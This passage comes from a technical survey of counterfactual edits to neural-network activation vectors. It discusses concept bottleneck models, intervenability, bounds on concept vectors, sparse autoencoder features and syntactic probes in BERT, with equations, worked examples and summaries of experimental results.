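At low values of λ, the vector stays plausible because the edit barely makes the requested change. The edit that uses the covariance makes the full change and still leaves the vector ordinary. The trade-off between validity and plausibility in the table therefore comes from the distance used, at least when a covariance matrix describes the natural vectors well.

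The other edit has the drawback of being less sparse, since it changes both hidden coordinates and the Euclidean edit changes only one. The number of coordinates matters little in itself, because nobody has to read or act on a list of them. An edit through a real probe usually changes most coordinates anyway, since a real probe rarely relies on just one.

The more serious issue is what the second coordinate represents. Suppose the first coordinate represents edema, the second represents an enlarged heart, and the downstream network uses only the second. The sparse edit, to (−1, 1), leaves the output unchanged, which correctly indicates that the network does not use its representation of edema. The plausible edit, to (−1, −0.6), changes the output, so an observer might wrongly conclude that the network uses that representation. The sparse edit is therefore more useful for isolating a cause.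 However, a doctor who wants a better prediction of what a real case would look like may prefer the plausible edit, because a patient without edema is less likely to have an enlarged heart.

Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, choose the second option. A concept bottleneck model is a network with a layer that outputs the concepts themselves, so a user can overwrite a prediction directly. In the version of Vandenhirtz and colleagues, the network also predicts how the concepts vary together. If a user says that a bird's main colour is yellow, the model becomes more confident that its crown is yellow too. The update for the concepts that the user did not correct is

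$$\bar\mu_{\text{rest}} = \mu_{\text{rest}} + \Sigma_{\text{rest},S}\, \Sigma_{S,S}^{-1}\, (\eta'_S - \mu_S)$$

where S is the set of corrected concepts, η′ their new logits, and μ and Σ the predicted means and covariances. If the two coordinates above were concept logits, this formula would give 1 + 0.8 × (−1 − 1) = −0.6, the same result as before. The user makes a sparse correction, and the model turns it into a less sparse but more plausible one.

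They also set an explicit limit on the edit. The new logits must lie within a region around the model's prediction that, for a normal distribution, amounts to

$$(\eta'_S - \mu_S)^\top \Sigma_{S,S}^{-1} (\eta'_S - \mu_S) \leq \chi^2_{|S|,\,1-\alpha}$$

The right-hand side is a standard statistical threshold, set at the 99% level. For a single concept with variance 1, it allows a shift of about 2.6. The limit applies to concept logits, and hidden activations may behave differently. It is also centred on the model's prediction for the image, so it bounds how far the edit moves from that prediction but does not test whether real images produce the edited logits.

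On bird photographs, this way of choosing logits worked better than moving them to the 5th or 95th percentile of their values in the training data. Looser limits worked slightly better than tighter ones, so the benefit seems to come mainly from moving related concepts together.

### Whether the edits improve predictions

A valid edit may still make the final prediction worse. Laguna and colleagues therefore define intervenability, the average reduction in the prediction loss after an edit:

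$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}_y\big(g(z), y\big) - \mathcal{L}_y\big(g(z'), y\big)\Big]$$

Here y is the true label, and the average is over examples and requested concept values. If an edit raises the probability of the correct label from 0.3 to 0.8, the usual logarithmic loss falls from 1.20 to 0.22, so that example contributes 0.98. A negative score means the edits increase the loss on average.

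None of the five criteria for loan counterfactuals corresponds to this measure. An explanation of a refused loan does not have to make the bank's model more accurate. A corrected image keeps its true label because the correction changes only how the network represents it, whereas the true outcome for an altered applicant is usually unknown.

Laguna and colleagues add that a good network can have low intervenability. If the concepts have nothing to do with the label, the network's predictions should not depend on them. If the layer already represents the concepts almost perfectly, supplying the correct values does little to improve the predictions. Intervenability thus measures how useful the edits are for a given task and set of concepts, and a high score does not imply that the edited vectors are natural.

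They tested the method by setting more and more concepts to their true values. The table compares the original classifiers with versions whose downstream network they trained further on edited vectors.

| Data | Examples | Concepts | Effect of edits on the original classifier | Effect after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, label depends only on known concepts | 50,000 | 30 | Improved predictions | Much larger improvement |
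| Synthetic, 90 relevant concepts unknown | 50,000 | 30 | Improved predictions | Larger improvement |
| Animal photographs (AwA2) | 37,322 | 85 | Improved predictions | Larger improvement |
| Bird photographs (CUB) | 11,788 | 112 | Improved predictions | Much larger improvement |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 60,000 | 143 | Improved predictions | Larger improvement |
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR) | 54,276 | 13 | No useful improvement | Clear improvement |
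| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 49,408 | 13 | No useful improvement | Clear improvement |

For CIFAR-10, a language model wrote the list of concepts and a vision-language model labelled the images, so the method does not need human annotation. On the animal photographs and the X-rays, the further-trained networks outperformed concept bottleneck models, although those models had learned the concepts from the start.

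The failure on the original X-ray classifiers is surprising because the correct concepts nearly determine the answer. An image with pneumonia or edema has an abnormal finding by definition, so a network that used the correct findings written into its hidden layer should make almost no errors.

Further training improved the results but changed only the downstream network, so for a given image and set of corrections, the edited vector z′ was the same before and after. The vector must therefore have contained enough information, and the problem lay in how the original downstream network responded to it. Either weak reliance on the findings or a poor response to unnatural vectors could still explain this.

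### λ and the choice of distance

In the plot of synthetic data, doubling λ from 0.2 to 0.4 moved many edited vectors outside the area covered by the natural ones. The main experiments used λ = 0.8, which Laguna and colleagues chose as an average case and did not tune. They say anyone who wants plausible vectors should adjust λ accordingly.

This advice conflicts with their results on accuracy. They tried five values of λ from 0.2 to 3.2 on the synthetic data and on the animal photographs, and higher values improved accuracy more on both. This is expected, because the edits used the true concepts and a higher λ enforces them more strictly. But anyone who tunes λ for accuracy will then choose edits that are less likely to be natural. The results also suggest that vectors outside the natural distribution do not always harm the output, since the untuned networks kept improving as the edits became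 stronger.

The plot is weak evidence about the other experiments. It doesn't include λ = 0.8 or any images, and the same λ can have very different effects in different layers, depending on the scale of the activations and the probe's weights. The directions it omits can also matter a great deal. In the two-coordinate example, natural vectors vary most along the diagonal where the coordinates are equal. The edited vector (−1, 1) has exactly the average position along that diagonal, so a plot of that direction alone would place it in the middle of the natural vectors. Its squared Mahalanobis distance of 10 comes entirely from the perpendicular direction.

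Laguna and colleagues also repeated the experiments with the cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$d(z, z') = 1 - \frac{z \cdot z'}{\lVert z\rVert\, \lVert z'\rVert}$$

With the changed distance measure, the edits helped the original networks less on the synthetic data. On the animal photographs, they slightly lowered the AUROC, which is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The users' corrections were still true and the network was the same, so the change of distance measure alone made a helpful edit slightly harmful. Laguna and colleagues suggest choosing a distance measure that suits the layer.

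Cosine distance is a poor measure of closeness in the two-coordinate example. With the first coordinate fixed at −1, the cosine distance from (1, 1) is 1.00 for the vector (−1, 1) but only 0.45 for (−1, 5), and it keeps falling as the second coordinate grows, so minimizing it would push the vector infinitely far away. The penalty version of the objective would not necessarily go that far, and nobody has shown that this problem caused the drop on the animal photographs. But proximity is a reasonable substitute for plausibility only if the distance reflects how natural activations vary. Wachter and colleagues had a similar problem when an unweighted distance gave a student a negative grade average. Anyone could see that this result was absurd, but an absurd activation vector is hard to recognize because it looks like any other list of numbers.

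### Training the downstream network on edited vectors

The further training uses the edit procedure as part of its objective:

$$\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_y(g(z'), y)\big], \qquad z' \in \arg\min_{\tilde z}\; \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_c\big(q(\tilde z), c'\big) + d(z, \tilde z)$$

For each batch of labelled images, the program computes the activation vectors, sets a random half of the concepts to their true values, and edits the vectors to match. It then adjusts the downstream network to predict the correct label from the edited vectors, keeping the first part of the network and the probe fixed. On the synthetic data, edits still worked after training on 0.5% of the original concept-labelled examples, about 50 of them.

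Laguna and colleagues expected this training to make the network rely more on the concepts. The downstream network probably also learns to handle edited vectors. These may still be far from anything a real image produces, but the network has now trained on vectors like them. The experiments did not measure how natural the vectors were, so this is an inference, but two results support it. When the researchers instead trained the network to predict the concepts and the label together, using the same concept labels but no edited vectors, later edits helped less. With the cosine distance, which had worked poorly for the original networks, training on edited vectors was as effective as before. The choice of distance matters less if the network can learn to handle whatever vectors the procedure produces.

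A bank could retrain its loan model on invented applicants, but it would not know which of them would repay, and retraining would not make their circumstances attainable. With a hidden layer, the original image provides the true label, and no person has to reach the edited state, so training can remove much of the practical reason for requiring plausibility. Counterfactual training, which Altmeyer and colleagues proposed for input changes, instead changes the classifier until its counterfactuals resemble real data.

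This solution is less attractive for explaining the original classifier, because the edits describe a different downstream network. The two networks perform differently even on unedited images. Further training raised the AUROC from 0.789 to 0.808 on the larger X-ray dataset, and the new network performed visibly worse than the original on the bird photographs.

Training could even teach the downstream network to handle edited vectors differently from natural ones. In the two-coordinate example, a large gap between the coordinates is common in edited vectors and rare in natural ones, so the network could learn to treat the gap as a sign of a user's edit and infer the label from it. It would score well on intervenability, but its response to an edit would reveal little about how it processes a real image. This possibility is most relevant for the X-rays, where the corrections nearly determine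 the label.

If the network mainly adapts to particular edits, it should handle others less well. A later paper on concept bottleneck models, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026), provides some evidence. It considers models that pass extra, unlabelled information to the downstream network because the listed concepts are incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that this leakage can be benign if the extra information covers what the concepts leave out and stays separate from the part that an edit changes. Training the model to predict the label after a user has corrected every concept is meant to encourage this.

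Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, prove that a correction can do arbitrarily large harm even when a model comes arbitrarily close to meeting those conditions. As a simplified example, suppose a model misreads a bird's wing colour in one photograph out of ten, and an extra, unlabelled number equals 1 in exactly those photographs. The downstream network can learn to reverse the colour whenever that number is 1, which always gives it the true colour. If a user corrects the colour in one of those photographs, the extra number stays at 1, so the network reverses the correct value and gets the answer wrong. The corrected colour is true of the bird, and both values are common on their own, but real images never produce the two together.

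Verghese and colleagues tested such models on the bird photographs, using 80 different sets of 50 concepts and correcting the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. Without special training, correcting all 50 raised the average loss by 0.0198. Training on fully corrected states turned this into a reduction of 0.0019. Yet in 91.2% of the orders, the loss was still higher at some intermediate point than before any correction. They then added a penalty for any single correction that increases the loss,

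$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S)\big]$$

where ℓ_S is the loss after correcting the concepts in S and i is the next concept. This exposed the downstream network to many partly corrected states during training, and the share of harmful orders fell to 51.4%.

The results fit the idea that a network adapts to the states it was trained on and remains vulnerable in others, but the harm was usually small. At the worst point in an order of corrections, the loss rose by an average of 0.0054 after training on fully corrected states, and by 0.0004 with the added penalty. The training used by Laguna and colleagues also carried over to some extent, since it always corrected half the concepts but still helped when they corrected more or fewer. Their figures are averages over many images and choices of concepts, so individual sequences of corrections may still have done harm.

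Changing how the program sets a corrected concept can matter more. Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, add a covariance module to a finished bottleneck model, so that correcting one concept also changes related ones. They trained one version without corrections and another with corrections that always moved a concept's probability close to 0 or 1. The table gives the area under the curve of label accuracy against the number of corrected concepts, scaled to a maximum of 1.

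| How the program sets a corrected concept | Trained without corrections | Trained with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Probability close to 0 or 1, as in training | 0.9680 | 0.9708 |
| Within the confidence region of Vandenhirtz and colleagues | 0.9657 | 0.9379 |
| 5th or 95th percentile of the model's predictions | 0.9665 | 0.9036 |

Training with one kind of correction gave a small gain for that kind and a much larger loss for the others. The gain also depended on which concepts the user corrected first. The table covers the case where the user starts with the concepts the model is least sure about. When concepts were chosen at random, the version trained with corrections did worse even on the kind it was trained on (0.8846 against 0.9081). Hoffmann and colleagues trained only the covariance module and left the network that predicts the label unchanged. The experiment shows that a system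 can specialise in the edits it was trained on, but it is only indirect evidence about the downstream networks of Laguna and colleagues.

One could also make the edits themselves more natural instead of relying on training. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) extends the covariance approach to the extra, unlabelled variables. Several of its co-authors also helped propose the original edit procedure. When a user corrects a concept, the conditioning formula that turned (1, 1) into (−1, −0.6) also updates these variables. In the wing-colour case, the extra number could then change along with the corrected colour.

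The model worked well on a version of the bird data with only 22 concepts. It classified 68% of the photographs correctly before any correction, against 49% for a similar model without extra variables, and more than 90% after a user had corrected every concept. But this performance depended on training with corrected concepts. When Marcou and colleagues left out that part of the training and gave the model 500 extra variables, corrections hardly changed its accuracy, whereas a model of the same size that had the training responded strongly.

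Updating the extra variables was therefore not enough for the corrections to affect the prediction, possibly because the update was too weak. Marcou and colleagues note that concepts and extra variables can vary together across images even if the model learns little covariance between them for any single image. The comparison also kept the update in place throughout, so it cannot show how much the more natural edits contribute once a network has trained on them.

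## A misclassified image explained by adding or removing concepts

Laguna and colleagues' method needs a user who knows which concepts a network has misread. *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2022) addresses the case where someone can see that a label is wrong but not why. In the paper's example, a network labels a photograph of a zebra as an African hunting dog. A program searches for a change to the activation vector that would produce the label "zebra" and reports that change as a list of concepts to increase or decrease, such as more "stripes" and less "polka dots".

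Abid and colleagues took three requirements from the literature on counterfactual explanations. The edit must lead to the right label ("correctness"), contain realistic amounts of each concept ("validity"), and change only a few concepts so that people can understand it. Their "validity" is a form of plausibility, which they enforce with an upper and a lower bound on each concept.

### Concept vectors, weights and bounds

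To represent a concept such as "stripes", the researchers collect 100 images that show it and 100 that do not. They pass these through ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and record the activation vectors in its last hidden layer. A linear classifier then finds a flat boundary between the two groups. The concept vector c is the vector of length 1 perpendicular to that boundary, and the concept's reading for an image is

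$$r_i(z) = c_i \cdot z + \phi_i$$

where φ is a constant. The reading is the distance from the boundary, and it is positive if the linear classifier detects the concept. The researchers defined 170 concepts, including objects, settings, textures and image qualities such as blur. They kept the 168 whose linear classifiers were right on at least 70% of held-out images.

The program looks for a weight w for each concept:

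$$\min_{w}\; \mathcal{L}\Big(g\big(z + \textstyle\sum_i w_i\, r_i^{\max} c_i\big),\, y\Big) + \alpha \sum_i |w_i| + \beta \lVert w \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^{\min} \leq w \leq w^{\max}$$

Here y is the true label, 𝓛 penalises a wrong output, and r^max is the concept's highest reading in the example images. A weight of 1 adds as much of the concept as the strongest example contains. This scaling makes concepts comparable, as the median absolute deviation does for loan features. However, it depends on a single extreme image. The α term pushes most weights to zero, and the β term discourages large ones. Unlike the edit by Laguna and colleagues, this search includes the downstream network g, so it looks for concepts that affect the label.

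The upper bound depends on whether the image already shows the concept:

$$w_i^{\max} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } r_i(z) > 0 \\ \dfrac{r_i^{\max} - r_i(z)}{r_i^{\max}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the highest reading for stripes is 4 and the zebra photograph has a reading of −1. The weight can be at most 1.25, which raises the reading to 4. If the photograph had a reading of 1, the program could not add stripes. Similarly, it can only remove a concept that is present, and it can lower the reading no further than the lowest in the data. The published formula for this lower bound gives a positive number because it divides by the lowest reading, which is negative. Dividing by the highest reading gives the intended limit. After each step of the search, the program resets any weight outside its bounds to the nearest permitted value.

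The bounds work much like Ustun and colleagues' sets of available actions, since both depend on the starting point and rule out certain directions.

### Twenty planted correlations

Normally nobody knows which concept caused a mistake, so Abid and colleagues built 20 models with a known fault. Each was trained to recognise five kinds of animal from 750 images, in which one animal always appeared with a particular object or setting. The model whose training images showed dogs only in snow recognised 76% of dogs in new images with snow and 12% in new images without it. For each model, the researchers ran the search on 50 misclassified images that lacked the planted concept, and checked whether that concept was among the three highest-scoring concepts.

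| Method | Share of images with the planted concept in the top three | Median rank of the planted concept |
|---|---|---|
| Full search | 0.95 | 1.85 |
| One concept at a time | 0.91 | 2.00 |
| CoCoX | 0.73 | 4.63 |
| Random choice | 0.02 | 82.65 |

CoCoX is an earlier method for finding concepts that change a label. Abid and colleagues had to rebuild it from a description that left out some settings, so its score may understate its performance. They also ran their own search on a model without planted correlations. In 17 of the 20 scenarios, the search never ranked the tested concept in the top three, but it ranked water there for 66% of bird images and horses there for 50% of dog images. Some of its success in the water and horse scenarios may therefore come from associations that the researchers did not plant.

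The full search beats the one-concept version almost entirely because of the scenario with dogs and chairs, where it scored 0.98 against 0.36. Without that scenario, both methods average 0.94. The one-concept version lacks the joint search, the sparsity penalty and the bounds, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the bounds.

The experiment is also a weak test of whether edits need to be realistic. Abid and colleagues retrained only the final layer of each model, and the concept vectors lie in the layer just before it. The downstream network therefore computes one weighted sum of z for each label. If u is the list of weights for "dog", adding a vector v changes the score by

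$$u \cdot (z + v) - u \cdot z = u \cdot v$$

This is the same for every z, natural or not. A network this simple has no hidden pathway that an unrealistic edit could activate, so the search could succeed with vectors that no image produces.

Abid and colleagues give qualitative evidence for the bounds. They trained a model on 50 images of dogs with water and 50 of dogs with beds. The one-concept version suggested adding water to a photograph that already showed water, and a bed to one that already showed a bed. The bounded search lowered the scores for those concepts. The paper shows a few such images but reports no count of how often the bounds improve an explanation. The unbounded suggestion is also informative, because it correctly indicates that the model associates water with dogs, but it poorly explains why the model misclassified a dog that was already in the water.

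### Skin photographs and chest X-rays

Abid and colleagues also applied the search to a classifier for 114 skin conditions. Its training data for allergic contact dermatitis included 259 images of the lightest skin types but only 24 of the darkest. The classifier missed this condition in 24 test images of dark skin, and for 23 of them "dark skin type" was among the three concepts with the most negative scores, meaning that removing it would help correct the prediction. Whether an explanation is actionable depends on who receives it. A patient can't act on this one, but a developer can collect more images of dark skin. For other photographs, the search identified blur, hair or too distant a view as the problem, which a photographer could often fix.

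A dermatologist judged these explanations plausible, but taking a sharper photograph and checking whether the label changes would give stronger evidence. The researchers ran a test closer to this on 25 photographs of green apples. As they gradually turned the images grey, the classifier became less confident and the search's score for adding "greenness" rose. On the skin images, the search sometimes returned irrelevant concepts such as "water" or "ashcan". The researchers suggest that the vectors for these concepts resemble those of relevant skin textures missing from the list.

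In the X-ray case, a classifier for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) had trained only on frontal images. On 150 side-view images that it misclassified, "lateral view" always received the most negative score. This fits what the researchers knew about the training data. Few other concepts could have received that score, though, because the researchers learned only six clinical concepts for this test and the bounds allow negative scores only for concepts that are present. It is also unclear what the edited vector represents. A frontal X-ray of the same patient would differ from the side view in almost every part of the image, and moving along one concept vector is unlikely to reproduce all those differences.

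### What bounds on single concepts allow

The bounds limit each concept separately and contain no information about which combinations occur, so they can allow edema without lung opacity.

They can even fail to limit a single concept. Suppose two concept vectors of length 1 have a cosine of 0.6, meaning that they point in fairly similar directions. Adding a units of the first and b units of the second changes the two readings by

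$$\Delta r_1 = a + 0.6\,b, \qquad \Delta r_2 = 0.6\,a + b$$

One unit of each therefore raises each reading by 1.6. If both readings start at −1 and the highest in the data is 3, the bounds allow four units of each, which together raise both readings to 5.4, far above that maximum. Forbidding a concept is also unreliable. If the image already shows a bed, the program cannot add "bed", but four units of a similar vector for "headboard" would still raise the reading for "bed" by 2.4. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) describes this kind of entanglement between concept vectors and how it can produce misleading explanations.

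Requiring every final reading to stay within its observed range would prevent such overshooting but still allow unseen combinations. For example, if there are 20 independent readings, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the highest observed value is 3, an edit could move all 20 to 3. The squared Mahalanobis distance would then be 20 × 9 = 180, whereas natural vectors average 20 and exceed 45 only about once in a thousand cases. If the edit moved only two readings to 3 and the others stayed typical, the distance would be about 36, which 1.5% of natural vectors exceed. The sparsity penalty, introduced to help the reader, can also help keep the vector plausible.

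Checking concepts jointly is easier when the edit applies to concept labels. *Counterfactual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures how closely the whole set of labels in a counterfactual overlaps with those from real examples. A hidden layer has further constraints that concept readings may not capture. In ResNet-18, the last hidden layer averages values after the network has set the negative ones to zero, so no image produces a negative coordinate there. Adding or subtracting a concept vector can easily make a coordinate negative, and the bounds do not prevent this.

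The direction of the edit may also be wrong. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, distinguish the direction that best reads a concept from the direction in which the activation vector moves when the concept is present. A concept vector perpendicular to a classifier's boundary is a reading direction. One can estimate the other direction from how the coordinates vary with the reading:

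$$\hat s_i = \frac{\operatorname{cov}[z, r_i]}{\operatorname{var}[r_i]}$$

For the correlated two-coordinate layer discussed earlier, this gives (1, 0.8), the direction of the edit that used the covariance. The estimate shares that edit's drawback of including concepts that merely tend to occur with the chosen one. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) show in *Concept activation vectors* that the reading direction can also vary, depending strongly on which images without the concept the researchers happen to choose.

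Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) use a similar bound in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*. They describe an image's activation vector as a weighted sum of learned directions, record the range of each weight on real images, and move one weight to the end of its range. They call this "a trust region rather than a manifold guarantee", since they do not otherwise constrain the edited vector. They then use a generative model to turn the edited vector into an image and run the real classifier on that image.

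This extra step ruled out most of the apparent label changes in one experiment, where a classifier distinguished fireboats from lifeboats. According to a linear approximation of the classifier, editing the direction for water jets changed the label of 444 images. Only 109 of the decoded images changed the real classifier's answer, and in 92 of those the water-jet component had also moved as intended. For a direction that an automatic tool had named "hertfordshire", 309 apparent changes fell to 4. Unrealistic vectors may explain part of the drop, but so may errors in the linear approximation and the image decoder.

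### What a sparse edit counts

Income and debt have meanings independent of the lender's model, but the coordinates of a hidden layer may have none. Suppose an edit changes one of two coordinates by 1. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same edit changes both coordinates by about 0.71, although its length is still 1. In a layer with hundreds of coordinates, almost any rotation would spread a change in one coordinate across all of them.

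One can make such a rotation part of the network without affecting its output. If R is the rotation matrix and u the next layer's weights for a label, then

$$(Ru) \cdot (Rz) = u \cdot z$$

Every image receives the same scores as before, but the number of coordinates that an edit changes can be completely different. Counting the changed units is therefore informative only if the units mean something. Schwalbe (2022) reports in *Concept Embedding Analysis* that some researchers expect concept vectors with few nonzero coordinates to be easier to interpret, but this expectation also depends on the units being meaningful.

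Bender and colleagues encountered the problem when they extracted directions by how much the activations varied along them. On synthetic images of squares, this recovered the foreground and background colours but mixed the axes for position, because variance does not determine a unique set of axes. To compare explanations, they measure changes along axes that people chose, such as how blond and how male a face looks, using a separate network to read them. Their score for a change Δ along d axes is

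$$\frac{\sqrt{d} - \lVert \Delta \rVert_1 / \lVert \Delta \rVert_2}{\sqrt{d} - 1}$$

With two axes, a change along only one of them, (1, 0), scores 1, and a change split equally between them, (0.71, 0.71), scores 0. On a classifier for blond hair, their edits averaged 0.61, against 0.21 for a method that uses a single fixed direction for each classifier. They acknowledge that the comparison favours their method, because the separate network and their own directions came from the same annotations.

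Abid and colleagues count concepts instead of coordinates, so rotating the axes makes no difference. Their count does depend on which concepts are on the list. When they removed "snow" from the list and repeated the test on dogs in snow, the highest-ranked concepts were mountain, car, dog, minibike and headlight. When they removed "bed", the highest-ranked were sofa, dog, bedclothes, muzzle and headboard. The researchers regard these as useful hints, but it now takes several concepts to describe a fault that one would have described.

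Duplicates can also inflate the number of concepts reported. If the list contained two identical vectors for snow, splitting a weight of 1 into two weights of 0.5 would leave the α penalty unchanged and reduce ‖w‖₂ from 1 to 0.71. Reporting two concepts would therefore give a lower objective than reporting one, although the edited vector is the same.

### Counting learned features

A sparse autoencoder offers a way to find meaningful axes without a list of concepts. It learns a large set of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them:

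$$z \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j, \qquad a_j \geq 0$$

Most of the amounts a are zero for any one input. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) uses a simple edit that multiplies the amounts in a chosen set S by a factor s:

$$z' = z + (s - 1) \sum_{j \in S} a_j d_j$$

The edit does not change the part of z that the autoencoder cannot reconstruct. This avoids unnecessary damage, but that part may still contain information that fits the old concept, like the extra number in the wing-colour example.

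In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) tested how many features such edits need. They gave GPT-2 Small, an early language model, sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a book to someone. The text stops just before the recipient's name, which should be "Mary". Each edit was meant to change one attribute in the activations, such as the recipient's name or the order of the names. As a target, they used the activation vector from a sentence that had the requested attribute. They then removed and added at most k features to bring the original vector as close to the target as possible. Finding the best set of features is computationally hard, so they chose them one at a time.

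| Source of the features | Features changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Averages for labelled names and positions | 2 | Usually matched the effect of the real vector in over 80% of cases |
| Autoencoder trained on these sentences | 2 to 6 | Changed the order of names, and the recipient to a small extent |
| Autoencoder trained on general text | Often 32 or more | Often replaced most of the original vector's content |

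Makelov and colleagues measured the size of each edit as well as the number of features it changed, because an edit that replaces everything succeeds trivially. Such an edit would also be fully plausible here, since its target is a natural activation vector. Plausibility alone therefore does not make an edit selective. As a baseline, they trained another autoencoder on the task sentences but kept its feature directions random. It performed about as well as the autoencoder trained on general text, so a successful edit that changes many features is little evidence that the features are meaningful.

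They also found that autoencoders sometimes split a concept with only two values into many features. According to *ClasSAE* (2026), an autoencoder may also mix a concept with others or fail to learn it. The number of features in an edit therefore depends on the autoencoder as well as on the network under study.

*Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) makes this dependence explicit by counting changes within a stated library of locations and directions. One location can contribute several entries, each with its own penalty. Zhang measures the squared size of the change separately and limits that size, the error in the target behaviour and changes to other behaviour. An edit could meet all these limits and still be implausible, because none of them requires the edited vector to be natural.

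Some recent results suggest that editing a single feature is often not enough to change a prediction. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), suppressing any one of eight selected features across the whole image never changed an aircraft classifier's prediction, apparently because the evidence was spread over several features. Bender and colleagues found that moving one sparse feature within its observed range often failed to change a decision, so they also move features in pairs. In these cases, sparsity conflicts with plausibility, because an edit must either involve more features or push one beyond its normal range. *TimeSAE* (2026), a method for time series, keeps changing a preselected set of features until the output is close enough to the target. It doesn't limit the size of the change, so selecting fewer features could make the changes less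 realistic.

The choice of features matters too. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) notes that researchers usually select features to edit because they vary with a behaviour. That correlation does not determine how much an edit will change the output. Even a feature with a sensible name can have unexpected effects. When Bender and colleagues edited only a feature named "tracks" in images of railway cars, the new image often had no car, just an empty track receding into the distance.

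*Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines named concepts with learned features. Part of its autoencoder represents concepts that people specify, such as a beard, each with a score for its presence and a map of its location. Another 36 features capture what the named concepts leave out. When the researchers rebuilt activations from facial concepts alone, the error was 40% to 47% larger in the background than on the face, whereas an earlier method had nearly equal errors in both. This suggests that the named part is fairly specific to faces. The researchers correct misclassified faces by raising or lowering the concept scores. Each score must stay between 0 and 1, but the scores can still form combinations that no face has.

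## A sentence's grammatical structure changed inside a language model

A concept can also be a relation between parts of an input, such as which words in a sentence belong together. The sentence "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling" has two possible structures. If the missing word is "were", the boy and the dog were both falling. If it is "was", the woman saw the boy, and only the dog was falling. In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) gave such sentences to BERT, a language model that predicts missing words. They edited its activation vectors until a probe detected one structure or the other, then checked whether the predicted word changed to match. They call the edited vectors counterfactual embeddings.

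### A tree as a set of distances

Linguists often draw a sentence as a tree in which each word hangs from the word it depends on. The distance between two words is the number of links between them, and it differs between the two structures:

| Pair of words | Distance with "were" | Distance with "was" |
|---|---|---|
| boy, dog | 1 | 3 |
| dog, falling | 2 | 1 |
| saw, boy | 2 | 1 |

BERT has an activation vector for every word at every layer. The simplest distance probe, which Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019, multiplies the difference between two words' vectors by a matrix B and takes the squared length of the result as the predicted distance:

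$$\hat d_{ij} = \lVert B(z_i - z_j) \rVert^2, \qquad \min_B \sum_s \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \big|d_{ij} - \hat d_{ij}\big|$$

Here d is the true distance and |s| is the number of words in sentence s. Tucker and colleagues trained this probe on 5,000 entries from the Penn Treebank, a collection of text annotated with syntax trees. They also trained versions with two and three layers, and a depth probe, which predicts how far each word is from the top of the tree.

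To edit a sentence, the program keeps the probe q fixed and changes the vectors to reduce the probe's error for the requested tree t:

$$\min_{z'} L\big(q(z'), t\big), \qquad \text{starting from } z' = z$$

Suppose "dog" has the vector (0, 0), which stays fixed, "boy" has (1, 1), and the probe uses only the first coordinate. The probe predicts a distance of 1² = 1 between the two words, which fits "were". For "was", the distance should be 3. If x is the first coordinate of "boy", the loss is |3 − x²| and its gradient is −2x, so a step of size 0.1 multiplies x by 1.2. Over three steps, x becomes 1.2, 1.44 and then 1.73, where the predicted distance is 2.99. The vector for "boy" is now (1.73, 1).

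This objective has no sparsity or plausibility term and, unlike the objective of Laguna and colleagues, no distance term. The edit stays near the original only because it starts there and takes small steps, and it ends when the loss has not improved for 5,000 steps.

### Where the output followed the probe

Tucker and colleagues tested one BERT model that predicts missing words and another that other researchers had trained further to answer questions.

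| Model | Example | Sentences | Did the output follow the requested structure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing words | The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling. | 243 | Yes, with distance probes |
| Missing words | When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran. | 60 | Yes, with distance probes |
| Question answering | The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge. Who was desperate? | 192 | No consistent effect |
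| Question answering | The woman saw the boy with the telescope. Who had the telescope? | 144 | No consistent effect |

For the example with the boy and the dog, they measured the share of probability on plural verbs among five candidate words. With the three-layer distance probe, edits towards the "were" structure raised this share significantly at layers including 6 to 14. At layers 4 to 21, plural verbs were more probable after these edits than after edits towards the "was" structure. In the second set, where the gap takes either an adverb such as "immediately" or a noun phrase such as "she", edits towards the two structures led to different predictions at layers 5 to 19. Edits through the depth probe had no consistent effect, although that probe also read BERT's vectors well.

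In the question-answering model, the choice of layer affected the answer more than the choice of structure did. Yet the trees decoded from the edited vectors had the requested structures, so the edits were valid as measured by the probe, even though the output did not change to match. Tucker and colleagues suggested that this model might not use the syntax the probes detect, but said they could not prove it.

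### What would make an edit adversarial

Freiesleben calls an altered image adversarial only if the classifier mislabels it. An edit in a hidden layer could cause an error in either the probe or the downstream network, so at least three outcomes are possible.

An edit may change the probe's prediction without changing the language model's output. Suppose "boy" would have the vector (1.73, 1.73) in a real sentence with the "was" structure, and the downstream network uses only the second coordinate. Editing the vector to (1.73, 1) then changes the prediction but not the output.

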